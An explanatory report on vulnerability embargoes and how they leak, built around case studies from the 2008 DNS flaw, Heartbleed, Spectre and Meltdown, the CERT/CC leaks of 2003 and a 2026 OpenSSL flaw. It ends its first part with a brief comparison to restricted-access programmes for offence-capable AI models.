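# How Embargoed Vulnerability Disclosures Leak, and What That Implies for Restricted Access to AI Models

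## What is a vulnerability embargo, and who is told before the public?

A vulnerability embargo is an agreement among those who know of an unpublished software flaw to keep it secret until a set date. The delay gives the makers of affected products time to prepare fixes, so that users can install them on the day attackers first hear of the flaw. The practice is common. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of teams that handle security emergencies, cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% published everything immediately.

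A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or a service that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working attack that uses it, often a short program or a specially built file. A patch is a code change that removes the weakness. Anyone who compares the code before and after a patch has a good chance of finding the flaw, so releasing a patch comes close to disclosing it. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2025-15467, identifies a flaw in a shared catalogue so people can be sure they mean the same one. An advisory is a public notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected and fixed versions.

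Secrecy is harder to keep when a flaw affects many companies' products than when it involves only one researcher and one company. This usually happens because the companies all use the same free component, as with Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, notified 1,643 vendors about flaws in the logging component Log4j and is "reasonably certain" that it missed more than a few, according to its *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*. Several organizations may also supply different layers of one product. Repairing the Android flaw Stagefright, for example, required work from the open-source project, the phone makers and the carriers. Sometimes separate makers repeat the same mistake in their own code. An exploit for one such mistake, a web-server weakness called httpoxy, turned up in 2016, and the investigation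 led to 14 CVE numbers.

Makers whose products share a vulnerability agree on a joint date for publishing their fixes, because the first fix shows attackers where to look in the other products. If one maker publishes on Monday and the rest on Friday, the customers of the slower makers are exposed until Friday.

### One embargo from report to advisory

CVE-2025-15467, a stack buffer overflow in OpenSSL, went through the usual stages in the winter of 2025–26. A malformed encrypted message could make the library write past the end of the memory it had set aside for that message. OpenSSL later disclosed that Stanislav Fort of the security firm Aisle reported the flaw on 14 December 2025 and that Igor Ustinov developed the fix. As far as the public record shows, only Fort and OpenSSL knew about the flaw for thirty days after the report.

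On 13 January 2026 a notice also went to the distributors, the organisations that package OpenSSL into operating systems, with release planned for 27 January (Openwall, 2026). Under OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, such notice usually goes out two weeks before a release. Makers of general-purpose operating systems receive it. Some projects derived from OpenSSL also do, provided they have many users and give OpenSSL similar notice in return. OpenSSL may also notify organisations it has a commercial relationship with. During those two weeks a distributor has to adapt the fix to whatever older version of OpenSSL it ships, test it and have it ready for release.

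Tomas Mraz of the OpenSSL project posted the advisory to a public mailing list on the planned date (Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*), and users of the 3.6 series, for instance, could upgrade to version 3.6.1. The embargo had held, but the advisory was incomplete. On 10 February Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix reported that the flaw also affected a related message format. Even a successful embargo makes such omissions more likely, because fewer people look at the problem.

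This story has no coordinator because OpenSSL already knew whom to tell. A coordinator such as CERT/CC steps in when the finder cannot reach a maker, or when there are too many makers for one person to handle. It passes on the report, helps set the disclosure date and may publish its own advisory.

More organisations could have leaked the secret in the second stage of the OpenSSL embargo than in the first. In this report, a participant is an organisation that knows about a vulnerability before the public, and a reader is a person inside a participant who can see the secret. One participant holding the secret for one day is one organisation-day. The finder's firm and OpenSSL accounted for 60 organisation-days in the first thirty days. If all 24 members of the distributors' mailing lists received the notice, they added 336 in the last fourteen days.

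### The linux-distros list

Those mailing lists are the best-documented standing arrangement for early notice. Openwall, a security project for free software, runs them and publishes their rules in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. In August 2026 the linux-distros list had 20 members, among them Debian, Red Hat, SUSE, Ubuntu, Amazon and Microsoft. A second list, distros, had those members plus FreeBSD, NetBSD, OmniOS and Oracle Solaris, for a total of 24. That total counts Oracle twice because it is a member once for each of its operating systems.

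Anyone who reports a flaw to the lists must propose a public disclosure date no more than 14 days away. Openwall prefers fewer than 7 days, and slightly more than half of the reports from January to October 2026 met that preference. If the fix is already in a public code repository, Openwall generally considers the flaw public and wants it reported on oss-security, the open mailing list where every embargoed report must eventually be posted. Only named individuals, not whole departments, can subscribe to the private lists, and the list server encrypts each message separately to each subscriber's key.

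Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their own users or, in rare, extreme cases, to protect the infrastructure those users most depend on, with changes that reveal as little as possible. They may tell a colleague about the flaw only if that work requires it and the colleague agrees to the same terms. During the embargo, they may not tell customers about the flaw or send them even an unexplained fix, since a customer could work out the flaw from it. A member who breaks these rules must urgently tell the reporter and the list, investigate, and then report how far the information spread and how they will prevent another leak.

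Much of this was custom until June 2017, when the lists' administrator wrote it down together with the conditions for joining (Solar Designer (2017), in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*). An applicant needs users outside its own organisation, someone to vouch for it, and a public record, going back at least a year, of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. Solar Designer's reason for the last condition is that a week's warning would do little for the users of a distributor that is slow to release fixes, so there is no point in trusting it with the secret.

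The Linux kernel, the core of most of these systems, does not fit this arrangement well. Its developers have their own closed security team, which will hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. That period starts when a fix exists, whereas the linux-distros period starts with the first message, so the team urges reporters not to contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix. The team does not warn distributors itself either. In a May 2026 message shared by commenters on Hacker News' *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, wrote that the team is not allowed to notify anyone ahead of time, because it would otherwise have to tell everyone about everything. Whether Debian or Red Hat gets early word of a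 kernel flaw therefore depends largely on whether the reporter writes to them.

### Longer deadlines and the general guidance

Fourteen days is short beside the deadlines that some finders set. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, gives makers 90 days. PortSwigger's *First.org has issued new vulnerability disclosure guidelines* contrasts this with FIRST's decision to fix no timeline. The 90 days begin when the maker first hears of the flaw and have to cover writing the fix, and the threat of publication is there to stop the maker from delaying. The 14 days cover distributing the fix, in principle after it has been written, and by then far more people know about the flaw. Some projects now think 90 days is too long even for writing a fix. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, replaced its 90-day deadline with 30 days for flaws reported from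 1 August 2026, because it considered the longer wait a useless delay.

CERT/CC uses a simple calculation to show how the risk of a leak grows with the number of parties told. If each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking during a case, the chance that nobody leaks is about 99% with 10 parties, 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is purely illustrative, and CERT/CC concedes that the real probability is hard to measure. It advises shortening the embargo before cutting the number of parties, because leaving out an affected maker leaves that maker's customers unprotected, whereas a shorter embargo lowers the risk for everybody, as long as the fix is sound. CERT/CC also suggests staggering the notices, so that those who must write the patch hear before those who only need to ship it. OpenSSL's *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) describes the same trade-off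 and adds that a longer list of recipients also takes longer to notify.

FIRST asks for "a reasonable embargo period" unless there is clear evidence that the flaw is already public or under attack. When too many vendors are involved to keep a flaw secret, it offers a middle course, which is to announce when a fix is coming without describing the flaw. OpenSSL did this on 28 April 2016, five days before a release. FIRST and CERT/CC differ somewhat on how to treat leakers. FIRST suggests that a sharing group could expel them, and OpenSSL reserves the right to stop notifying them. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises against punishment but adds that everyone may choose whom to work with next time, which in practice may have much the same effect.

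### Four outcomes

An embargo holds if no outsider learns of the flaw before the planned date. It can end early if somebody makes the flaw public, by accident or on purpose. The flaw can also leak secretly to an attacker while the embargo continues, or an outsider can find it independently, which is called rediscovery.

Three of these appear in a 2015 draft from a disclosure working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. NTIA (2015) calls them intact, public leak and silent leak, and describes a silent leak as an embargo that is "believed to be in force, but isn't". The group, which had experienced members from Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CERT/CC, suspected that intact embargoes are rarer than people think, but it had no count to support this. It also held that a silent leak is worse than a public one. After a public leak, the makers can rush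 out a fix, and users can at least switch off the affected feature. After a silent leak, everybody keeps quiet as agreed, which protects the attacker.

These outcomes can overlap. If an outsider rediscovers a flaw and posts it, the embargo ends early although no participant leaked anything. Participants should still respond as they would to a leak. CERT/CC advises treating the embargo as over once details become public or evidence of attacks emerges, and publishing whatever advice exists. If a second person reports the flaw privately, the maker should check that the report is independent and then consider publishing sooner, since a flaw that two people have found is probably not hard to find.

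AI has made that last consideration more important. By mid-2026 the kernel's rules required reporters to treat any bug they found with AI help as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates disclosure for several large open-source projects, was "sorely tempted" to drop embargoes for these bugs altogether (Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*).

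Covert leaks are rarely recorded. An attacker who receives the secret typically wants both the flaw and its use to stay undetected, as FIRST points out. The participant who leaked it may not know, and so can't fulfil the duty to report it. On linux-distros, Amazon is responsible for watching public mailing lists and code repositories for premature publication, with SUSE as backup, but nobody can watch a private channel between a leaker and a buyer. Even when defenders catch an attack before the planned disclosure date, they can seldom tell whether somebody passed the flaw on or the attacker found it alone. The leaks that people can count are therefore overwhelmingly public ones, and the number of covert leaks is unknown.

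### The comparison with AI models

AI developers face a similar choice about whom to tell first when they build an offence-capable model, which can find software flaws and write working attacks on them. Instead of releasing such a model generally, its developer may run a restricted-access programme, which gives the model, or a less restricted version of it, only to vetted users. The usual hope is that defenders will find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. People compare this with an embargo because both give a chosen group a head start, which lasts only while every organisation in the group, and everyone with access inside it, keeps the advantage from spreading. In both cases, each added participant means more products defended but also one more possible source of a leak. A rival developer may also train an equally capable model and release it without such limits,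 much as someone outside an embargo may rediscover the flaw.

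## Did the largest embargoes hold?

Three embargoes stand out for the number of products affected: those for a 2008 flaw in the internet's naming system, Heartbleed in 2014, and the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018. All three ended two to sixteen days early, in much the same way. Someone outside the embargo found the flaw or worked out what it was, and a participant published only after that.

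### The DNS flaw, 2008

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as google.com into the numerical addresses of servers. An internet provider's name server looks up addresses for its customers and caches each answer for a set period, the "time to live". An attacker who gets a false answer into the cache can send all those customers to a fake bank or mail server. This attack, called cache poisoning, goes back at least to 1989.

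By 2008, two obstacles made it hard to forge a reply to a name server. Each question the server sends carries a random number, one of about 65,000, and the server accepts only a reply with the same number. The attacker has to guess that number, and the forged reply has to arrive before the real one. If the real reply arrives first, the server stores it and does not ask again until the time to live runs out. Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, got around the second obstacle by making the server ask about a series of addresses that do not exist, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. The server has no stored answer for any of them, so each one gives the attacker another chance, and one success is enough to pass as the authority for everything that ends in google.com. His test attacks took as little as 10 seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart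 of the Internet* (2008).

Kaminsky telephoned Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the problem in under a minute and asked him never to repeat it on an unsecured mobile phone. The flaw was in the design of DNS itself, so no single vendor could fix it. On 31 March 2008, representatives of 16 vendors met in secret at Microsoft's campus in Redmond. Some had boarded their flights without knowing what the bug was. The group agreed on a temporary fix that raised the number of forged replies an attacker would need from tens of thousands to billions, and they hoped it would also hide Kaminsky's method. All the vendors would release it on 8 July.

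The vendors kept to the agreed date. Microsoft published its patch that day, with Cisco, Sun and Vixie's organisation due to follow within hours. By then, many more organisations than the original 16 knew about the flaw. The blog post *Dan Kaminsky Breaks DNS* (2008) reproduces a CNET report in which Art Manion of CERT/CC described who knew. They included vendors of DNS servers, a longer list of companies whose products contain DNS clients (among them AT&T, Akamai, Juniper and Netgear), and response teams in other countries. The secret still lasted the full 99 days from the meeting to the release. Counting only the 16 vendors, that is 1,584 organisation-days without a known leak.

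A second period of secrecy began on the day of the patch. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days, so that companies could install the fix, and promised to reveal the details on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The request was unpopular. Administrators had to decide whether to alter a system that everything else depended on, using a patch that interfered with some corporate firewalls, without being told what it was for. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security wrote on Twitter that he was "doubting there's really any meat" to the announcement. To win over the sceptics, Kaminsky held a conference call with Ptacek and another researcher, Dino Dai Zovi. He convinced them both, but this meant that two more people could leak the secret.

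On 21 July Halvar Flake, a German reverse engineer who thought silence did more harm than speculation, published a guess about how the flaw worked. He had read some introductory material, including the German Wikipedia article on DNS, and warned that he was probably wrong. A detailed explanation of the flaw then appeared on Matasano's site. According to Bitdefender, a security company, the post confirmed that Flake had the right idea, and its author was one of the few experts Kaminsky had briefed. Matasano quickly took it down, but copies had already spread, and CircleID's *DNS Security Flaw Secret Leaked Prior to Set Date* urged readers to patch as fast as they could. The details had stayed secret for 13 of the planned 29 days.

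The Matasano post was a leak, since its author had learned the secret from Kaminsky. But the embargo did not depend on Matasano alone.

Kaminsky wrote in his slides for a later conference, *Black Ops 2008* (2008), that the first outsider to work out the flaw had needed about two days, and that the idea that nobody can reverse-engineer a bug was now "officially discredited". Most of the researchers who knew or guessed the details kept quiet while people patched, but from 8 July onwards the details stayed secret only as long as outsiders chose not to publish them.

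Attack code was public by 23 July, and Metasploit, which writes sample attacks for testing, soon had two modules for the flaw. According to CircleID's chronology, US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, stressed the urgency of patching on 24 July, and reports of possible attacks followed on 28 July. In one of the first attacks, someone took over some of AT&T's servers to show people a fake Google home page full of the attacker's own advertisements. When Kaminsky spoke on 6 August, more than 120 million broadband customers were protected and 70% of Fortune 500 companies had patched, but 30 to 40% of name servers were still vulnerable. Another sixteen days of secrecy would have protected some of them. Many of the others had gone unpatched for four weeks, including two when attack code was public, so a longer embargo is unlikely to have made their operators patch sooner.

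### Heartbleed, 2014

Heartbleed was a more ordinary programming mistake. *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) recounts that a German graduate student who volunteered for OpenSSL made it in 2011, a British consultant approved the change, and nobody reviewed the code after its release. Anyone who could connect to an affected server could read pieces of its memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys.

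Google found Heartbleed around 21 March 2014, and Neel Mehta of its security team reported it to OpenSSL on 1 April. The planned disclosure date was 9 April. Nobody has fully explained why Google took eleven days to report the flaw. In the Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*, security researcher Troy Hunt suggested that Google may have been repairing its own machines first, a huge job because it had a million servers when he last heard.

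On 3 April, engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security-testing firm, became the second group to find the flaw. They came across it at about 9.30 in the morning while adding features to their test tools, and by 14.30 they had reported it to NCSC-FI, the Finnish national cyber security centre, which acts as a coordinator. According to Jussi Eronen (2014), who worked there, NCSC-FI staff reproduced the flaw within a few hours, then spent a couple of days writing a technical report and preparing to notify the affected makers. They also asked CERT/CC for a CVE number for "a critical issue in OpenSSL", without saying what the issue was.

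For four days, two groups kept the same flaw secret without knowing about each other. OpenSSL, the one organisation that could fix it, did not hear from the Finnish group during that time. Michal Zalewski (2014) pointed out that somebody had registered heartbleed.com on 5 April, two days before NCSC-FI contacted OpenSSL, and found it "somewhat perplexing" that Codenomicon had time for this first. Codenomicon's chief research officer, Ari Takanen, told eWEEK that the firm had handed the matter to NCSC-FI within hours so that a coordinator could deal with it.

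Subscribers to the oss-security list later compiled a timeline of Monday 7 April, now in the oss-sec mailing list archive. At 05:56 a Red Hat engineer, Huzaifa Sidhpurwala, entered the bug in the company's tracker. At 06:10 he wrote to the distributors' private list, giving no details but offering them to anyone who asked. According to *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, bennyboy64's summary of the Sydney Morning Herald's reporting, Red Hat notified SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and ALT Linux that morning. At about 15:30 NCSC-FI finally reported the flaw to OpenSSL. OpenSSL added the fix to its code repository at 16:53 and published the advisory at 17:27, about two hours after the Finnish report and two days earlier than planned.

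Kurt Seifried of Red Hat gave the likely reason in another message on the oss-sec mailing list. He reasoned that if two groups had found the flaw independently, and each had a way to reproduce it, attackers had probably found it too, so it was better to tell everyone at once than to wait two more days. He added that there might be other factors he did not know about. The Illawarra Mercury also reported that the second discovery "spooked" OpenSSL. The decision fits CERT/CC's guidance for duplicate reports and is hard to fault given what OpenSSL knew that afternoon. There is no sign that a participant leaked the flaw, and Eronen was firm that Codenomicon had found it independently.

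The choice of who heard early is harder to defend. CloudFlare, which protects and speeds up websites for other companies, published a blog post within an hour of the advisory, saying it had known about the vulnerability for a week. Seifried read the post as crediting Codenomicon and NCSC-FI for the tip. Eronen denied this, saying that Codenomicon had told only NCSC-FI and that NCSC-FI had told only OpenSSL. The timeline marks the source of the tip as uncertain, with Google and OpenSSL as the candidates. Amazon had far more customers to protect but did not know. A security specialist at a large Linux distributor, speaking anonymously, told the Illawarra Mercury that the whole thing was "bungled horribly".

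The Heartbleed embargo lasted six of its planned eight days. By the time OpenSSL published, at least ten organisations knew of the bug: Google, OpenSSL, CloudFlare, Red Hat, the four distributors that Red Hat told, Codenomicon and NCSC-FI. According to its statement in an Openwall thread (2014), NCSC-FI had planned to warn makers of software, operating systems and appliances, but OpenSSL published before that work was done. The distributors had about eleven hours to prepare instead of two days.

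FireEye's Mandiant division reported that an attacker had exploited Heartbleed to get past a client's virtual private network, and FireEye thought that up to 150 million downloads of Android apps might be at risk, according to eWEEK's *Heartbleed Saga Continues*. Most of this would have happened whatever the publication date. The embargo's early end caused the scramble of the first two days, when administrators knew of the flaw but some distributors had no package ready for them.

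### Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–18

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them in advance, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of fast memory. A program can detect these traces by timing how quickly data comes back. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero used them to read memory that should have been out of reach. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) explains that an attacker on one virtual machine in a data centre could read the host's memory and, through it, the memory of another customer's machine. Horn (2018) described three variants, two known as Spectre and the third as Meltdown.

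Horn reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have fallen on 30 August, but on 7 August Google granted more time. Its parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that it extended the deadline twice, to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, according to Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs*. The final planned disclosure date was 222 days after Horn's report, almost sixteen times the longest embargo that linux-distros accepts.

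#### Who knew, and when

The news spread in stages, and the first stage went wrong. Project Zero does not give the rest of Google early warning of the vulnerabilities it finds. It told the chip makers by email that the rest of Google did not know and that informing others was now up to them. The chip makers missed that passage, assumed that Google knew, and notified companies such as Microsoft. Google's incident responders heard in mid-July, 45 days after everyone assumed they had, according to Matt Linton of that team in SearchSecurity's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018).

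Linux developers waited longer. Greg Kroah-Hartman said that some of them heard rumours on 25 October, and only because another very large operating-system vendor had pressed Intel to act (Kerner, 2018, *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown, Spectre Response*). Intel briefed SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical, the maker of Ubuntu, separately and did not let them talk to each other until the last week of December, and each developed its own solution. Oracle and Debian heard nothing. Computer makers received an advisory about one of the Spectre variants on 29 November, under a nondisclosure agreement, according to SearchSecurity's *Intel Spectre vulnerability memo raises questions of OEM disclosures*. The BSD projects, another family of free operating systems, had about eleven days' notice, most of it over Christmas.

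There is no public count of all the participants, but accounts of the affair name at least 14: Google, Intel, AMD, Arm, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Lenovo, Alibaba, Huawei, Red Hat, SUSE, Canonical and FreeBSD. Other Intel customers among computer makers and cloud providers also took part. Most participants kept the secret for weeks, while the chip makers kept it for seven months.

In January 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee sent nine questions to seven of these companies. According to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*, its leaders asked whether the companies that knew about the flaws had considered the effect of their secrecy on those "caught off guard". SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that none of the seven had told US-CERT or CERT/CC before the flaws were public. Google said it informs the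 makers and leaves all other notices to them. According to the summary of the letters in Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*, AMD had agreed to Google's deadlines and told nobody, and Arm had worked with its own customers.

Intel (2018) gave the fullest answer. It said that a core group developed the fixes, and that Intel then told certain computer makers and cloud providers what they needed to know to test and install them. Intel judged the risk to industrial control systems to be low because they seldom run untrusted code. It argued that telling their operators would not have produced fixes any sooner and would have raised the chance of premature disclosure. Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but it confirmed that US-CERT and CERT/CC both learned of the flaws from the public disclosure on 3 January.

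Some Chinese companies had known for longer. Lenovo confirmed it had done preparatory work before that date, and a person familiar with Alibaba said it had known too, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. Senator John Thune later said Huawei had also found out before the public, although CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* does not say from whom. The White House's top cybersecurity official said the National Security Agency did not know.

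Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, thought it a "near certainty" that Beijing had followed Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners. Alibaba's spokeswoman called the suggestion that it had passed anything on "speculative and baseless", and the researchers the Journal interviewed knew of no misuse. If a silent leak did happen, we would expect to see about this much evidence. Lenovo makes computers and Alibaba runs China's largest cloud service, so they were reasonable companies to tell, but US-CERT's absence from the same list looks odd.

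#### How it came out

The first public clue to Meltdown was a patch written for another purpose. By the middle of 2017, a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria had written KAISER, a change to Linux that separates the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs. The team wanted to stop programs from discovering where the kernel keeps things, and did not yet know that the same separation blocks Meltdown (Taipei Times, 2018). Linux developers who did know finished the patch in public, using the weakness KAISER was meant to fix as a plausible cover story. They had no cover story for Spectre, because the words "speculative execution" would have revealed the flaw, so they worked on those patches in private.

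The cover story was unconvincing, because the change slowed some tasks by 5 to 30% and Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development and normally blocks such patches, let it through. Kees Cook, who works on kernel security at Google, recalled the reaction in *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018): "Wow, Linus is happy with this, something is terribly wrong". Similar changes appeared in test versions of Windows in November and December. Willison (2018) quotes an observer who saw "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure".

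Over Christmas Tom Lendacky, an engineer at AMD, wrote to the public kernel mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the change. AMD had good reason to avoid a needless slowdown, but Lendacky also explained that its chips were safe because they do not allow certain "speculative references" to protected memory. Readers could infer that Intel's chips did allow them, which was the flaw. On 1 January 2018 the blog Python Sweetness wrote that an embargoed bug appeared to affect all current Intel processors. The next day The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) pieced together most of Meltdown from the patches, the slowdown and AMD's message.

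By 3 January a PhD student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam had a working program that read kernel memory, according to an update from The Register that m3griffi (2018) forwarded to a university mailing list. Google published the same day, citing "existing public reports and growing speculation" and the resulting risk of attack. The embargo had lasted 216 of its planned 222 days.

Intel told Congress that information had "leaked". Only AMD's message really fits that word, and in it Lendacky revealed only a clue to the flaw. Outsiders inferred the rest from public code. Researchers at Graz also found the flaw independently. According to Changelog's *Keeping Spectre Secret*, they finished their own exploit on 3 December and wrote to Intel at once, and Michael Schwarz, one of the team, heard back nine days later. An outside team's finding a flaw five weeks before the planned disclosure date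 strongly suggests that others can too.

#### What the lost six days cost

The first patches caused serious problems, and the embargo's early end does not explain all of them. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told the Senate that Intel's updates made machines unstable. A Microsoft update for Windows 7 mistakenly let any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the computer, and another stopped some AMD machines from starting. He attributed the problems to the complexity of the flaws and, "in some cases", to the lack of lead time.

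Six more days would probably not have been enough for Intel to catch the fault in its updates. It had supplied the first of them to other companies on 24 December and withdrew them only in late January, well after the planned disclosure date. Other participants did lose testing time. An engineer named Puranik told All About Circuits that many people were still testing their patches because they thought they had until 9 January. The early disclosure also meant that governments could not be briefed as planned. Manion noted that Microsoft offers qualified governments five days' warning of coming disclosures, and this one came six days early.

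Companies outside the embargo had a worse January, and would have been just as unprepared if disclosure had come on 9 January as planned. Joyent, a cloud provider, complained that others got "a six-month head start". DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January. Staff at Divio, which hosts websites, learned of the flaws when everyone else did and made customers' sites read-only until fixes arrived. US-CERT, also caught by surprise, first linked to an advisory saying that only a new processor would fully remove the flaws, and later had to change its advice to installing patches.

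Opinion on the embargo was divided. Cook thought that the secrecy had been relatively successful and that the real failure was in whom the companies had notified. He said that if the news had broken in July, the world would have waited months for fixes. Manion agreed that the process was "reasonably successful" but thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing an early end. He dated the first public signs to November and said that in his experience a long embargo was unlikely to hold for a case this big. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer on the same panel as Cook, thought state-level attackers had probably learned of the flaws at the same time as the participants, by watching their channels. In that case, he said, open work on the fixes would have served everyone better. Jonathan Corbet of LWN mentioned rumours that the flaws had been for sale before disclosure. Neither Huang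 nor Corbet offered proof. Cook's argument seems the stronger one for Meltdown, because its fix was ready when the news broke. It is weaker for Spectre, because some of the patches written in private did not fix what they were supposed to, according to Corbet.

### Embargoes that ended on schedule

Failures like these lead to congressional letters and conference panels, but when an embargo holds and the advisory comes out, few people ask how many companies knew. Any list of famous cases will therefore make large embargoes look more fragile than they are.

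Foreshadow, the next big processor flaw, is a good comparison because many of the same companies had to handle it. This variant of Meltdown and Spectre became public on 14 August 2018. That was the second Tuesday of the month, when Microsoft releases its regular fixes, as were 8 July 2008 and 9 January 2018, so it was almost certainly the planned date. Two weeks later Kroah-Hartman, still angry about the first round, said that this time Intel had properly notified the Linux developers in advance and worked with them on the fixes. "Intel has gotten better at this," he said, and he did not mention the embargo ending early.

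Intel let more developers cooperate on Foreshadow than it had in 2017, and the flaw still stayed secret. One case can't show that wider notice is safe, and secrecy may have been easier because a new patch against speculative execution attacks would have stood out less by August. But the case is evidence against the idea that Intel had to keep the Linux companies apart to protect the secret. Kroah-Hartman also described a lasting back channel between Windows and Linux developers, who now fixed bugs for each other.

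This group also includes the first stage of the DNS embargo, which involved at least 16 vendors and held for 99 days, and the embargo on the OpenSSL flaw of January 2026. In the table, "days held" counts from the first report or meeting to publication, and the last column excludes harm that would have followed publication on any date.

| Case | Participants | Days held | Planned date | Actual date | Cause of early end | Harm from early end |
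|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw, until the patch | 16 vendors at the first meeting, more later | 99 | 8 July 2008 | 8 July 2008 | None | None |
| DNS flaw, technical details | The same group and researchers briefed after the patch | 13 of 29 | 6 August 2008 | 21 July 2008 | Flake's public guess, then a leak on Matasano's site | Attack code within two days; attack on AT&T's servers |
| Heartbleed | At least 10 | 6 of 8 | 9 April 2014 | 7 April 2014 | Rediscovery by Codenomicon | Distributors had hours to prepare instead of two days |
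| Spectre and Meltdown | At least 14 | 216 of 222 | 9 January 2018 | 3 January 2018 | Inference from public patches and AMD's message | Unfinished testing; no advance briefing for governments |
| Foreshadow | Intel, Linux developers and others; number unknown | Start date unknown | 14 August 2018 (presumed) | 14 August 2018 | None | None |
| OpenSSL, CVE-2025-15467 | Aisle, OpenSSL and up to 24 distributors | 44 | 27 January 2026 | 27 January 2026 | None | None |

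## How do participants and coordinators leak?

In the three largest embargoes, outsiders did most of the damage by finding the flaw or working it out. In other cases the secret leaked from inside. Sometimes a participant, or one person within it, passed on what the coordinator had sent. Sometimes an intruder broke into the participants' shared communication system, such as a mailing list or a case-tracking website. An intruder there can read every secret on the system, whereas a participant can leak only the ones it has received. It is hard to tell afterwards which kind of leak occurred, and in two of the best-documented cases nobody has managed to.

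### The CERT/CC leaks of 2003

On Saturday 15 March 2003, someone using the name Hack4life posted two unpublished vulnerability reports to Full-Disclosure, a public mailing list. A third followed on Sunday. CERT/CC had sent all three in confidence to software makers, and about 50 of them had the full set (Fisher 2003, *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process*). Hack4life wrote from Hushmail, an encrypted email service that made the sender hard to trace.

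One report described a cryptographic weakness in version 4 of Kerberos, a system that lets users prove who they are across a network. An attacker could use the weakness to impersonate anyone on that network. Another described how to recover a server's private encryption key by measuring how long it took to reply. The third concerned XDR, a library from Sun Microsystems that many other vendors had copied into their own systems. For that one, hack4life (2003), in *Overflow in SunRPC-derived XDR libraries*, posted CERT/CC's draft advisory, with the release date still given as "March xx".

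In June Hack4life leaked another flaw, this time in programs that display PDF files on Unix and Linux. A user who clicked on a link in a malicious PDF could unknowingly run the attacker's commands. CERT/CC later published the dates on which it had notified each maker, in *Integer overflow in Sun RPC XDR library routines* (2003), *Various UNIX and Linux PDF readers/viewers execute commands embedded within hyperlinks* (2003) and its notes on the other two flaws. The following chronology combines those dates with press reports from the time.

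| Flaw | Makers notified | Leak | Official release | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun XDR library | 11 December 2002 | 16 March 2003 | 19 March | March, day not fixed |
| Timing attack on private keys | OpenSSL on 11 February, most others on 12 March | 15 March | 17 March (OpenSSL's advisory) | Unknown |
| Kerberos 4 | 5 March | 15 March | 17 March | June |
| PDF viewers | Adobe on 8 May, most others on 15 May | 13 June | 18 June | 23 June |

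The leaks did uneven damage. Details of the timing attack had appeared on another website the day before, so attackers learned almost nothing from that leak. The makers had known about the XDR flaw for 95 days, and since CERT/CC meant to publish it in March anyway, the leak brought the release forward by twelve days at most. The Kerberos leak was much worse. Researchers at MIT had planned to publish in June and instead put out an advisory and patches within two days. In the advisory, *Cryptographic weaknesses in Kerberos v4*, Yu (2003) warned that an attacker who knew the protocol could easily build an exploit from the leaked text, although he knew of none in circulation. He also asked for the text to be removed from the Full-Disclosure archive. The list's moderator refused, citing the archive's editorial integrity, according to *Leaked Bug Alerts Cause a Stir* (McWilliams, 2003).

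Many of the companies that knew about the Kerberos flaw during the embargo may not have needed to. CERT/CC's list of vendors for that flaw has 56 entries, with ten marked as affected, six as not affected, and 40 as "unknown", often with no statement from the vendor. A coordinator can't know in advance whose products are affected, so it has to ask widely.

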